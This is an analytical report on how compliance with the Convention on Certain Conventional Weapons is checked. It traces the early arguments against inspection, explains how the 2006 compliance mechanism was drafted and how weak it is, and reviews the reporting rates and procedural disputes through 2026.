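The oldest argument against inspection predates the Convention. In March 1974 Hans Blix, a Swedish delegate who later headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, told a conference in Geneva that limits on the use of weapons "would not require any measures of inspection". His speech is in the Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978). He argued that breaches would be evident in practically any armed conflict and that fear of retaliation would make them less likely. He cited the ban on gas, which he said states had respected throughout the Second World War. Japan used gas in China, but that exception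 fits his argument about retaliation, because China could not retaliate with gas.

Blix thought a ban on production would be almost impossible to verify, because anyone could make napalm from petrol and aluminium soap, and both would probably remain available. If an army dropped napalm, however, other countries would know immediately. He therefore recommended rules on use, partly because they would not require inspectors and partly because he did not expect inspection to work for anything stricter. At the same meeting, a West German delegate listed enforcement among the problems that any agreement would have to solve.

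Twenty years of experience with mines counted against Blix's optimism, because breaches were visible, as he had predicted, but continued anyway. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the (First Part) of the 14th Meeting* (1996) covers the session that adopted the amended protocol. Pakistan's delegate, whose government had co-sponsored the self-reporting text, said there that the indiscriminate use of mines had been at its worst after the original protocol entered into force, and that some states bound by it had violated it. New Zealand's delegate, whose government had co-sponsored the commission, concluded that states could not be relied on to be "self-policing".

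Part of the explanation is that it may be unclear who committed a visible breach, such as laying the mine in the farmer's field. Retaliation is also a poor deterrent, because the mines protocol forbids its parties to direct mines at civilians even in reprisal. A state whose farmers are being maimed by mines therefore may not lawfully respond in kind.

Blix's argument also did not apply to the amended protocol's technical standards, because a laboratory can test them in peacetime. The argument still fits the protocols on fragments and incendiary weapons fairly well, but it works only for rules on use.

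India instead proposed a complete ban on mines in civil wars. Its delegate said that limited restrictions would be hard to monitor and enforce in such wars, especially when one side was not a state. Norway, although it sponsored the commission, also thought a total ban would be easier to enforce than stronger restrictions. Under a total ban, nobody has to determine whether a particular mine had a permitted fuse or was properly fenced off.

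### Secrets and sovereignty

An expert sent to examine a mine might also see other military equipment nearby, such as a radar. The best evidence that governments worried about this is that the states that wanted inquiries wrote protections into their own drafts. The 1994 text let a state shield sensitive equipment, information and areas unrelated to the inquiry. A further clause, still in brackets, let it invoke constitutional limits on searches and seizures if it made every reasonable effort to meet the team's legitimate needs in other ways. The American annex of 2001 specified what equipment the team could bring and added a protection for "the conduct of actual military operations".

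Such shielding works well if the object is small and easy to separate from its surroundings. An expert can check whether a mine is detectable enough without seeing a plan of the depot. A minefield in use is harder to inspect without revealing secrets, because its layout is part of an army's defences. In wartime, a government could have claimed the exception for military operations for almost any minefield, so the annex would have protected secrets best in the cases where an inquiry mattered most.

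The objection applies to rules on use, but it is stronger against rules on production and possession, because inspectors would have to enter factories and depots rather than a field where the weapon has already exploded.

A related objection concerned sovereignty. China's delegate told the closing session in 1996 that interference in other countries' internal affairs was "far from extinct", and that humanitarian concerns had to be balanced against the right of self-defence. He was defending the military use of mines and did not mention the commission. But the same conference was extending the mines protocol to civil wars, so with the commission in place, a foreign team could have arrived at a day's notice to question an army about its campaign against rebels. A government fighting an insurgency had reason to prefer the consultation, transparency and cooperation that Cuba's delegate recommended.

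Belgium's delegate gave the reply. Without a mechanism for verification and punishment, he said, states could avoid their new obligations whenever they wished.

### Danger and delay

The sponsors knew they might be sending experts into a war. Under the 1994 draft, the Secretary-General would send the team only when conditions were safe enough, which could mean waiting until the fighting stopped.

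The procedure was slow even without a war. Under the commission's draft, up to ten days could pass between the request and the team's arrival: seven to convene the commission, two to decide and one for notice. The American annex allowed four weeks to convene the meeting, three days' notice, two weeks in the country and a week to write the report. That is 52 days, not counting time for the parties to debate the request and assemble the team.

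A 52-day delay would make an inspection useless for a surprise attack with a decisive weapon, but evidence of mine use lasts. According to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 11th Meeting* (1996), South Korea's delegate told the conference that hidden mines on former battlefields had injured many civilians long after the Korean War. A team that arrived two months or even two years late could still lift a mine and measure its signal. Its findings could also help get the mines cleared, because the 1994 draft obliged a state that had violated the protocol to see that they were cleared, or to help pay for the work if it could not clear them itself. Evidence of an incendiary attack disappears faster, as wounds heal and people rebuild, so delay would do more harm to an inquiry under Protocol III.

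This objection, too, applies mainly to rules on use, because it assumes that the violation happens on a battlefield. Inspectors counting mines in a depot in peacetime face little danger.

### The fact-finding commission that already existed

Opponents of new machinery could also point out that the laws of war already provided for a fact-finding body. Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, provides for the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. It has 15 members of high moral standing and acknowledged impartiality, and states elect them with a fair balance between regions. The Commission can inquire into alleged grave breaches and other serious violations of the Geneva Conventions and Protocol I, and can use its good offices to help the parties return to respecting the rules.

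The Commission can investigate a state only with that state's consent. A state can consent in advance by making a declaration, but the declaration applies only to requests from other states that have made one. Otherwise, the accused state must agree to each inquiry. The Commission sends its report to the states concerned and may publish its findings only if all the parties to the conflict ask it to. The United States, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined Protocol I. China joined but has not made the declaration, and Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019.

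The Commission has existed since 1991 but did not carry out its first inquiry until 2017. The request came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose monitors were observing the war in eastern Ukraine, rather than from a state using Article 90. An explosion had destroyed one of the monitors' vehicles and killed a paramedic. The Commission led a forensic investigation, which found that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine. Its task did not include establishing criminal responsibility.

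The case shows that outside experts can investigate a mine explosion in a war zone when whoever controls the ground lets them in. But the Commission has large gaps as a substitute for a procedure under the Convention. Its mandate covers serious violations of other treaties, so it might not extend to a mine that lacks the required metal and injures only soldiers. The European Union still saw a need for a procedure under the Convention, and in a 2001 paper it proposed the Commission as a model. That model included voluntary recognition, which had left the Commission with little work.

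The argument from existing machinery applies only to rules on wartime conduct, because Article 90 covers nothing else. The Commission has no mandate to find out what a state is building or storing in peacetime.

### Cost

The drafts divided the cost of inquiries among the parties according to the UN's scale of contributions, and the expert group's secretary confirmed in 1994 that none of the money would come from the UN's own budget. The sums would have been small, since ten experts staying for the full two weeks under the American annex would have worked a total of 140 days. By comparison, Angola's delegate said in 1996 that clearing his country's mines would cost more than $6.6 billion.

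A bracketed clause in the 1994 draft could have made cost a real obstacle. It would have required the state that requested an inquiry to pay for it if the commission found no violation. This would have discouraged frivolous accusations, but also accusations from a poor country with mined fields and incomplete evidence. Under the seven sponsors' text of January 1995, all the parties would have shared the commission's costs.

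In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 14th Meeting (Second Part)* (1996), the delegate of Belarus described the heavy burden of carrying out arms agreements with the arsenal his country had inherited from the Soviet Union, and said Belarus could not expect outside help. His complaint was about the expense of meeting the obligations, which is the same whether or not anyone checks. Cost is a stronger argument against routine inspection of depots and factories, which needs permanent staff and never ends, than against an occasional inquiry into the use of a weapon.

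### Keeping the military powers in

The most consequential argument came from Russia's delegate, who urged the conference in April 1996 not to raise the protocol's requirements, particularly the military ones, so as not to frighten away potential parties. He said a "maximalist approach" would destroy what the delegates had already achieved. He was speaking about the requirements in general, but an inquiry that a state could not refuse was among the most demanding ones proposed.

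The states that might stay out mattered most. RFE/RL reported in 1996 that China wanted 25 years to meet the new standards on self-destruction, while others wanted compliance within ten, and that Russia, India and Pakistan also resisted most of the new restrictions. The final text allowed nine years, and all four accepted it. Their refusal to join the 1997 mine ban only partly supports the Russian argument, because they chiefly object to the ban itself.

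A state that gives up a weapon has an interest in knowing that its neighbours have done the same, and some hesitant states wanted verification. South Korea had stayed outside the Convention because of its security situation, but was considering joining. Its delegate asked for a "credible and effective verification mechanism" in the new protocol. Argentina's delegate argued that any further restriction had to come with verification because mines were cheap and easy to obtain.

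In 2001 the United States tried to solve this problem by proposing an annex that made inquiries optional, so that states that wanted them could have them without driving others out of the protocol. But the governments that had rejected verification in 1995 would have had no reason to accept the annex, so it would mostly have applied to states that were already willing to face an inquiry. The same dilemma applies to rules on production and possession, and is probably sharper there, because a military power concedes more by admitting inspectors to its factories and depots than by accepting an inquiry after an explosion.

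Switzerland's delegate said in 1996 that his government accepted the protocol, although it lacked an effective way to establish and punish violations, because even insufficient restrictions were better than none if they applied to the entire international community. Since decisions required consensus, the states that wanted compliance investigated could reject the weaker text but could not impose a stronger one. The American delegate said he regretted that the protocol had no mechanism for such investigations, but still called it a significant advance.

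## How the 2006 compliance mechanism works

The 2006 decision takes much of what Amended Protocol II already required of its own parties and extends it to the whole Convention. It also creates a list of experts whom a government can consult about its own obligations. The United Nations' *Report of the Third Review Conference* (2006) records that the parties adopted the decision on 17 November, the last day of the conference, and annexed it to their final declaration.

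Rivasseau had submitted an 18-paragraph draft on 30 October, the United Nations' *Draft Decision on Compliance* (2006). On 16 November he amended eleven of the paragraphs. The French version of the amendment is the United Nations' *Projet de décision relative au respect des dispositions* (2006). The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) lists both papers among the documents of the closing session. UNODA's summary of the adopted decision is consistent with the draft and amendment, so together the two papers are a close guide to what the parties agreed.

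### Consultation, meetings and reports

The first paragraph broadens the consultation clause in Amended Protocol II. It applies to every protocol and covers "any concerns" about the fulfilment of obligations, as well as problems of interpretation. The parties can consult directly, through the UN Secretary-General, or through other international procedures. The October draft called these other procedures "appropriate", the word used in Amended Protocol II. The November amendment changed this to "librement choisies" (freely chosen), for which UNODA gives the English word "voluntary".

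This change favours an accused state. Under the October wording, a government could have argued that an outside inquiry was the appropriate response to a serious accusation, and that the accused state's duty to cooperate included accepting one. The accused state could still have refused, because no procedure was compulsory, but it would have had to explain why an inquiry was inappropriate. Under the adopted wording, it can refuse without explanation.

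Under paragraphs 2 to 4, the Secretary-General was to convene the parties within a year, and they could agree to meet again after that. UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006) shows that the parties reserved up to one day for compliance at their meeting in November 2007. At that meeting they put implementation and compliance on the agenda of every future annual meeting, according to UN Geneva (2007).

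The meetings review how the Convention is working, consider matters arising from national reports, discuss assistance and prepare review conferences. They can also undertake "any additional actions" needed to achieve the Convention's aims. That phrase is broad enough to cover a request for an explanation or a fact-finding team. But the parties act by consensus, so the state under suspicion would have to agree to either. On the conference's first day, Rivasseau read out a statement that the parties had never taken a decision by vote.

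Paragraph 5 lists five subjects on which states provide information. The 2007 meeting adopted a reporting form for each, lettered A to E. The table shows what a state could enter about incendiary weapons.

| Form | Subject | Possible content on incendiary weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A | Spreading knowledge of the treaty among soldiers and civilians | Courses for pilots and artillery officers |
| B | Steps to meet technical requirements | Very little, since Protocol III sets no technical standards |
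| C | Legislation | A law that punishes unlawful attacks |
| D | Technical cooperation and assistance | Help with training or with drafting laws |
| E | Other relevant matters | Anything the state chooses to mention |

As under Amended Protocol II, states may choose which subjects to cover. None of the forms is specifically about stocks of weapons or their use in combat, so a government that had bombed a town could complete forms A to D truthfully without mentioning the attack.

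The October draft required states to provide the information before the meeting but set no annual deadline. The parties made reporting annual in 2007, and the Fourth Review Conference set the 31 March deadline in 2011. UNODA describes the forms as "recommended for use" and publishes each report unless the state that sent it objects.

### Laws, orders and the pool of experts

Article 14 of Amended Protocol II sets out duties on legislation, criminal penalties, military instructions and training. Paragraphs 7 to 9 apply these duties to every protocol that a state has accepted. The October draft does not mention military discipline, though a government could count a demotion or dismissal among the "other measures" it takes to prevent violations.

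These paragraphs add the most to Protocol III, which has no article on compliance. Its parties have now at least agreed to put the rules on incendiary weapons into military orders and to prosecute a commander who wilfully burns civilians in breach of those rules. The decision adds less to Protocol IV, because the clause on criminal penalties covers only harm to civilians, and the most likely victims of a blinding laser are soldiers.

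Paragraphs 10 to 16 establish a pool of experts, the mechanism's only new institution. Each party may nominate one expert per protocol, up to five in total. Experts must have a reputation for impartiality and recognised technical, legal or other competence. Nomination is optional, and Mauritius replied in 2007 that it could not provide an expert (United Nations, 2007).

Under the amended draft, a state can ask the experts only about "its own" obligations. When it asks, the Secretary-General consults with it to choose one or more experts from the list, considering their competence and geographical balance. The experts work in a personal capacity and send their views and any recommendations to the state and the Secretary-General. The requesting state pays for the work or finds donors, whereas all participants in the parties' meetings share the cost of the meetings according to the UN's scale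 of contributions.

The experts have no right to enter a country or see documents, though the state that consults them can allow both. The draft sets no time limit for their report and does not oblige the state to follow their advice.

The Secretary-General must nevertheless send a copy of the report to any other party that asks for it. Some governments apparently disliked this. The United Nations' *Report of the President-designate on the Issue of Compliance* (13 October 2006) lists the clause among four unresolved issues and advises that the parties could not restrict access further. It also advises that they could not broaden the experts' mandate, which suggests that other governments wanted the experts to do more.

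### How the draft became weaker

Three months before the conference, the text was a proposed treaty amendment. The table compares that version, the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2006), with the draft decision and the changes of 16 November.

| Matter | 16 August | 30 October | 16 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty amendment, in force after 20 ratifications | Decision that applies to every party on adoption | No change |
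| Later meetings | If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees | If the parties agree | No change |
| Information | Parties "shall provide reports" | Parties "will provide information" | No change |
| Criminal penalties | Appropriate measures to ensure them | The same, "where necessary" | No change |
| Other procedures for consultation | "Appropriate" | "Appropriate" | Freely chosen |
| Questions for the experts | The state's own obligations and its own problems of interpretation | The state's own obligations | No change |
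| Choice of experts | By the Secretary-General; the state may exceptionally object | By the Secretary-General in consultation with the state | The same, and only at the state's request |

The move from "shall" to "will" was deliberate. In UN drafting, "shall" usually marks a legal duty and "will" usually marks a political commitment. The November amendment probably softened more of the English verbs. According to the amendment, its changes to paragraphs 3, 9 and 17 do not affect the French text. All three paragraphs contained "shall" in the English draft, so the most likely change is a softer English verb that required no change in the French. If so, the clause on military orders and training no longer contains "shall" either.

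The power to investigate another state's compliance had also been dropped before August. In July 2005 the chair of the negotiations had proposed an optional Compliance Committee, set out in the United Nations' *Compliance* (2005). A state could have brought a case against another if both recognised the committee. The committee could have inquired into an alleged grave breach and issued a formal statement of concern, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The 2006 texts kept the outside experts but let a state use them only to examine its own compliance.

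### Whether the decision binds in law

The chair's 2005 paper cited an opinion from the UN's Legal Counsel and concluded that amending the Convention seemed the most appropriate way to create a compliance mechanism. In an October 2006 report, Rivasseau preferred a decision by the parties because they could agree on that more easily than on an amendment.

The case against treating the decision as binding is fairly strong. The Convention lets review conferences agree on amendments and new protocols, but it does not say that a conference can impose new duties by decision. The conference report lists 76 of the Convention's then 101 parties as participants, and another 27 states have joined the Convention since. Those 27 accepted the Convention and some of its protocols, but the decision is not part of either. Even the conference's final declaration only "notes" the decision in its passage on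 Article 7.

Some lawyers could still argue that the decision has legal effects. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later agreements between the parties are taken into account when interpreting a treaty. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a conference decision can embody such an agreement, even if adopted by consensus, provided it expresses the parties' shared view of what the treaty means. The clause on training might qualify as an interpretation of the Convention's existing duty to teach soldiers the rules. Annual reports and a pool of experts are much harder to describe as interpretations of the 1980 text.

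UNODA says the mechanism "requires" states to submit information, but *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (Fihn and Harrison, 2006) described it as voluntary. Later conferences used milder language than UNODA. The Fourth Review Conference called on the parties to submit compliance reports, and so did the Fifth (United Nations, 2017). This wording is weak evidence, since conferences also call on states to do things that treaties oblige them to do. But together with the change of verbs and the choice of a decision over an amendment, it suggests that reporting is a political commitment. A government that doesn't report may lose some standing with the other parties but has probably not broken the treaty.

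The decision complements the compliance rules in the protocols and does not weaken any duty that was already binding. A party to Amended Protocol II, for example, still has to report and consult under that protocol.

### State A accuses state B

State A believes that state B's aircraft dropped incendiary bombs on a barracks in the middle of one of A's towns. Its evidence is burn patients, videos from residents' phones and a bomb casing. Both states are parties to the Convention and to Protocol III, which forbids such attacks from the air, so B has broken the protocol if A is right. If B had not accepted Protocol III, it would have no obligations under it, and the undertaking to consult would not help A.

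A can take six steps under the decision:

1. **Ask B directly.** A sends its evidence and requests an explanation. B has undertaken to consult, so a flat refusal to talk would go against the decision. B can answer as late and as briefly as it likes, however, and can withhold its flight logs. It might reply that the bombs were smoke munitions, which the protocol does not count as incendiary.

2. **Write through the Secretary-General.** This makes the complaint more formal and may help if the two governments have cut diplomatic relations. The decision gives the Secretary-General no task of investigating the attack, and B can send him the same answer.

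3. **Propose an outside inquiry.** A could suggest the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission or a joint team of chemists and doctors. B can refuse, since other procedures are voluntary.

4. **Study B's compliance reports.** If B has reported that it trains its pilots in the rules on incendiary weapons, A can ask how the attack came about despite that training. B may have submitted nothing, or may have kept its report from the public.

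5. **Raise the attack at the annual meeting.** A can present its evidence to the other parties, and B can deny everything. The meeting cannot adopt a finding, or even a request for more information, over B's objection. B might also try to stop the debate from taking place. Some states have used procedural arguments to prevent substantial debates at past meetings, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025).

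6. **Turn to the pool of experts.** A cannot ask them whether B broke the rules. B could ask them to examine its own conduct, and A could then request a copy of their report. B would have to want the examination, though, and would help to choose the experts and decide what to show them.

A may have one indirect way to use the pool. If A's own air force holds bombs of the same model, A could ask whether it would violate Protocol III by dropping them on a barracks inside a town. The experts would have to decide whether the bomb is an incendiary weapon, which would answer B's claim about smoke. The amended draft appears to allow this because the question concerns A's own obligations. A would have to pay for the advice or find a donor, and the answer would not establish who bombed the town.

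The process stops there. A can formally accuse B, and B has several opportunities to answer, but nobody is responsible for deciding which of them is right. A can still publish its evidence, seek sanctions or go to the UN Security Council, as it could have done without the decision.

The Arms Control Association says that the Convention "spells out no formal process for resolving compliance concerns". This is accurate for the main text, which the 2006 decision did not amend, but misleading for the arrangements as a whole. Amended Protocol II and Protocol V contain consultation clauses, and the decision provides one for every protocol. As the example shows, these procedures allow a state to raise a concern but cannot resolve it if the other state does not cooperate.

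### Help for willing states

Supporters could defend the mechanism as a service to governments that want to comply. A small country may have old munitions from a former ally, no weapons laboratory and a military manual that nobody has revised for decades. Its officials may not know whether a particular round counts as incendiary. They are more likely to ask experts who can advise but have no power to condemn. If the same experts also heard accusations, a cautious ministry might prefer not to find out whether its weapons comply.

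According to the United Nations, Peru's delegate told the conference that a mechanism covering the Convention and all its protocols would be "a significant improvement". Fihn and Harrison, who wrote for a women's peace organisation that wanted stronger disarmament rules, judged the result similarly, although they noted that it lacked verification. The mechanism was also cheap to set up, because its list of names costs very little until somebody uses it.

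A poor country may need the experts' advice more than a rich one does, but it has to find the money before it gets an answer. Rivals can also obtain the experts' report, which might describe gaps in the country's training or defects in its weapons. A government can avoid both problems by asking an ally or the Red Cross for private advice. The pool of experts may therefore attract few states, because it suits only those that are willing to comply, unable to manage alone, and content to let others read about their difficulties.

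A more basic objection is that the mechanism does nothing about a state that breaks the rules on purpose. The decision's French title describes a "mécanisme de contrôle", and "contrôle" commonly means checking, but nothing in the decision makes B more likely to be caught. B can bomb the town, decline an inquiry and never consult an expert. The drafters could have helped willing states without giving up inquiries altogether, by keeping the confidential advice and adding the optional committee of 2005 for disputes. B would probably not have recognised that committee, but its refusal would have been public before the war, and A could have considered it when deciding how far to rely on B's promises.

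## The record of reporting and consultation since 2007

The compliance report is the only part of the 2006 mechanism that has left a regular public record, and fewer than half the parties have submitted one in any given year. According to the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2024), the unit received 833 reports between January 2007 and August 2024, with an average of 38% of the parties reporting each year. Reporting peaked in 2022, when 60 parties, or 48%, submitted reports.

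The table gives the unit's yearly figures and percentages calculated from them. Each report covers the year before the one in which it arrived. The 31 March deadline first applied in 2012.

| Year | Parties | Reports | Share of parties | Reports by 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 102 | 28 | 27% | 0 |
| 2008 | 104 | 28 | 27% | 0 |
| 2009 | 108 | 31 | 29% | 0 |
| 2010 | 111 | 29 | 26% | 3 |
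| 2011 | 114 | 39 | 34% | 3 |
| 2012 | 114 | 40 | 35% | 19 |
| 2013 | 115 | 49 | 43% | 26 |
| 2014 | 117 | 54 | 46% | 30 |
| 2015 | 119 | 56 | 47% | 37 |
| 2016 | 121 | 54 | 45% | 33 |
| 2017 | 123 | 58 | 47% | 33 |
| 2018 | 125 | 52 | 42% | 27 |
| 2019 | 125 | 45 | 36% | 27 |
| 2020 | 125 | 51 | 41% | 33 |
| 2021 | 125 | 49 | 39% | 32 |
| 2022 | 125 | 60 | 48% | 42 |
| 2023 | 126 | 55 | 44% | 41 |
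| 2024 (to August) | 127 | 55 | 43% | 24 or 30 |

The number of reports nearly doubled between 2010 and 2014, from 29 to 54. Since then it has ranged from 45 to 60, and the rate in 2024 was slightly lower than in 2014.

The 2024 analysis contains several inconsistencies. Its text puts the number of states that had never reported at 40, but its chart shows 41. The CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance Annual Reports Analysis* (2023) had counted 41 such states. One of them then reported for the first time, which reduced the number to 40, and a new state joined the Convention, which brought it back to 41. The text probably leaves out the new state.

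The two figures for punctual reports in 2024, 30 in the text and 24 in the chart, are harder to reconcile. Both are well below the 41 in 2023. If 24 is right, punctuality was the worst since 2012.

In both analyses, the unit also gave the year of the Fourth Review Conference, which set the deadline, as 2010, but the conference met in November 2011. The unit's own chart fits the later date, since only three states reported by 31 March in 2011 and 19 did in 2012. The unit may have been thinking of the 2010 decision that set the same deadline for Amended Protocol II.

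A few other figures look as if the unit carried them over from 2023. For example, the yearly rates average about 39%, rather than 38%. The total rose from 778 to 833 between the two analyses, and this increase of 55 exactly matches the number of reports the unit received by August 2024. Either no government reported between September and December 2023, or the unit left out the late reports. The second seems more likely, because the unit also says that reports arrive throughout the year. The most recent figures may therefore be slightly too low, but correcting them would probably not raise any year's rate above half.

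Regional differences are much larger than year-to-year changes. The next table uses the unit's 2024 figures for 126 parties, grouped by UN statistical region.

| Region | Parties | Never reported | Reported less than half the time | Reported at least half the time | Reports in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 26 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Americas | 25 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Asia | 30 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 12 |
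| Europe | 42 | 1 | 8 | 33 | 32 |
| Oceania | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Only three states, all European, have reported every year. Of the 40 that have never reported, 26 joined the Convention before 2007 and so have missed 18 reports each. In 2024, at most three new reports covered how African armies teach the rules.

### What governments write

Most reports repeat the previous one. In 2024, according to the CCW Implementation Support Unit, 49 of the 55 reporting states indicated no change in how they inform soldiers and civilians about the treaty, and one gave no information. The unit used only public reports, and five of the 55 were not public, so the 49 presumably came from 50 reports and the true proportion may be higher.

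Forty-four states reported no change in their legislation, and two gave no update. If the unit again worked from 50 reports, only four contained anything new on legislation.

A government can honestly submit the same report as the year before. If its army already covers the Convention in its law courses, it has nothing to add on training, and a criminal code that was adequate last year is probably adequate now. But other governments cannot tell from the report whether the courses still take place or whether an official copied the paragraph from the old form.

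The new entries on legislation mostly concerned subjects other than punishing violations of the protocols. In 2024 governments mentioned mine clearance programmes, rules on civilian explosives and control lists for goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2023, according to the CCW Implementation Support Unit, they mentioned penal provisions on unauthorised firearms, which the Convention does not regulate, and laws against terrorism and money laundering. Neither analysis mentions a new law that punishes violations of the protocols, although the 2006 decision calls for such laws where necessary.

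Form B is meant for reporting steps to meet the technical requirements, such as the 8-gram standard for mines. States used it in 2023 to describe mine clearance and a new training centre for deminers, and in 2024 to describe training on unexploded munitions. The unit mentions no test results or modified weapons.

Some entries were more useful. In 2023 one state said it had given companies in the arms trade a guide to the items and activities that the Convention prohibits. Protocol I depends mainly on manufacturers, and such a guide can reach them. Another state used a distance-learning course to teach its soldiers the rules on mines.

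Much of the remaining material describes help with clearing mines, including money, equipment and lessons to help civilians recognise danger. This work prevents injuries, but other governments learn little from these descriptions about how the reporting state's own army fights.

Neither analysis mentions a government admitting a breach, but they summarise only two years of public reports. More than 700 older reports could contain an admission, as could the 11 that governments withheld in 2023 and 2024. Still, a government has little reason to admit a breach on a form that does not ask about violations, when the admission could help its adversaries or support a prosecution.

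### The experts and the consultation clause

There is no readily available public record of who joined the pool of experts or of any state asking it for advice. Mauritius replied in 2007 that it had nobody to nominate, which suggests that the UN did ask for names. The unit's two analyses describe the mechanism without mentioning the pool. The actions on compliance in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) concern reports and do not mention the experts either.

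A government could still have consulted the pool, about old munitions for example, without any conference document mentioning it, because other parties get a copy of the experts' report only if they ask. But they can ask only if they know the report exists, so consultations this discreet would have done little to reassure them.

Formal consultation is even harder to trace, because two governments can consult directly without telling anyone. A request through the Secretary-General would be more likely to leave a document, but neither the 2016 declaration nor the unit's analyses mention one. The declaration records "with satisfaction" that no state had invoked Article 9 of the Convention, which deals with withdrawal, but it contains no similar statement about consultation, so it does not show whether any state had used that procedure.

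In a looser sense, the parties consult regularly. According to the United Nations document, by 2016 they had held eighteen annual conferences under Amended Protocol II and ten under Protocol V for "consultations and cooperation". Concerns about violations sometimes come up at such meetings. In 2016 some states were worried about growing reports of incendiary attacks on civilians. The conference condemned any such attacks and put Protocol III on the following year's agenda, but did not name a state that had carried one out.

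Delegates discussed compliance only briefly in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* (2024) shows that they took it together with the Convention's finances, the Implementation Support Unit and the programme that pays for some delegates to attend. UN staff gave four presentations, one of them on compliance. Under the same heading, which also covered any other issues, the list has only six more speakers before the session of 15 November, hardly enough for a discussion of 55 reports: Austria, Belgium, Israel, Russia, Human Rights Watch and Ireland, which read a joint statement on incendiary weapons.

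### Reporting under other treaties

States report more often when a treaty obliges them to, but many still do not report. The table compares the compliance reports with three other reporting systems, including that of the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on the international trade in conventional arms. The Arms Trade Treaty figures come from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat. The Protocol V figure comes from the United Nations' *Report on the 2021 Meeting of Experts of the High Contracting Parties* (2021).

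| Annual report | Basis | Reports received | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | Decision of 2006, probably a political commitment | 55 of 127, by August 2024 | 43% |
| Amended Protocol II | Treaty obligation | 68 of 107, by November 2025 | 64% |
| Protocol V | Treaty obligation, in the parties' view | 55 of 96, by August 2021 | 57% |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Treaty obligation | 70 of 115 due, by August 2026 | 61% |

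The years and cut-off dates differ, so small gaps between the rates mean little. The best comparison is for 2021, when the unit received 49 compliance reports and at least 55 reports under Protocol V. At least six governments therefore submitted a Protocol V report that year but no compliance report, although every party to Protocol V is also a party to the Convention.

The legal obligation may not explain the whole difference. Governments that joined the more demanding protocols may have been more diligent to begin with. Countries affected by mines also have practical reasons to report under the protocols on mines and explosive remnants, since a report can draw attention to their need for help.

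Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty fell after the reports for 2015. By the first conference after each reporting year, the treaty's secretariat had received 72% of the reports due for 2015 and between 54% and 64% of those due for each later year. It now has 87% of the reports for 2015 and 61% of those for 2025, but more than half of that gap exists because governments have had years to send in the older reports late. Each year, only between 35% and 50% of reports have arrived on time.

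Governments have become more secretive under that treaty, however, withholding 8% of the reports for 2015 from the public and 30% of those for 2025. Under the Convention they withheld five of 55 in 2024, or 9%. The contents may explain the difference. An arms trade report covers a country's weapons imports and exports, which buyers and sellers may want to keep private, while a compliance report that says "no change" contains nothing worth hiding. Because more of the arms trade reports are withheld, outsiders can read reports from about 40% of the states concerned under either arrangement.

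### Appeals and shortened meetings

Review conferences have mostly responded to the low reporting rate by asking for more reports. In 2016 the parties also made the chair of each annual meeting responsible for encouraging reports, and required the chair to tell the meeting what he or she had done. The rate rose from 45% in 2016 to 47% in 2017, but had fallen to 36% by 2019.

The 2011 deadline of 31 March seems to have worked better. Reports submitted by that date increased from three in 2011 to 37 in 2015, and the total number of reports rose from 39 to 56. The total had grown by ten in 2011, before the deadline applied, so other causes probably contributed. But reports under Amended Protocol II were also due on 31 March, so an official who already had to write one report by then could write the other at the same time.

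The parties to Protocol V have repeatedly called for more national reporting. In 2016 the review conference encouraged them to continue "to encourage a higher rate of national reporting". Their own conference used almost the same words in 2019, as the United Nations report shows, and so did the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, according to a United Nations paper (2025).

Even the annual discussion of compliance has become uncertain. The provisional agenda for the three-day meeting planned for November 2025 listed compliance as item 14 of 17 (United Nations, 2025). But in September, three regional groups of states told the Implementation Support Unit that they could not find a chair. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) says that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, nominated a Ugandan diplomat in October on the understanding that the meeting would last one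 day, hold no general debate and take only the decisions needed to keep the Convention's work going.

*Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) records that the delegates finished their meeting on 12 November 2025 in 31 minutes. They set the dates for 2026 and did not discuss compliance. States could submit their views in writing, but nobody could question a government about its report or conduct. The document list contains 19 working papers but no new analysis of compliance reports.

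Finding a president for the Seventh Review Conference was just as difficult. The Eastern European group gave up its turn, the Non-Aligned Movement had no candidate, and the parties approved the Swiss ambassador only in June 2026, five months before the conference. Varella finds the reluctance unsurprising after the procedural disputes at earlier meetings.

One of these disputes directly affects how the parties can hear about violations. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, records Russia's conditions for accepting the rules of procedure. Observers were to speak only on their own specialities and make no accusations against states parties in speeches or working papers. Otherwise, Russia would consider the decision on the rules void. The chair took note, and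 the committee confirmed the rules without objection.

Russia's delegate described such accusations as politicised and far-fetched, and said that observers should contribute constructively. Governments can still accuse each other directly. But the observers include organisations that collect evidence from wars, such as Human Rights Watch, and a state that repeats their allegations risks its relations with the accused government.

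The same dispute arose at the conference in November. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union, and a British advocacy group said that Russia's objections had forced the talks into an informal format. The UN's draft report did not say who was responsible.

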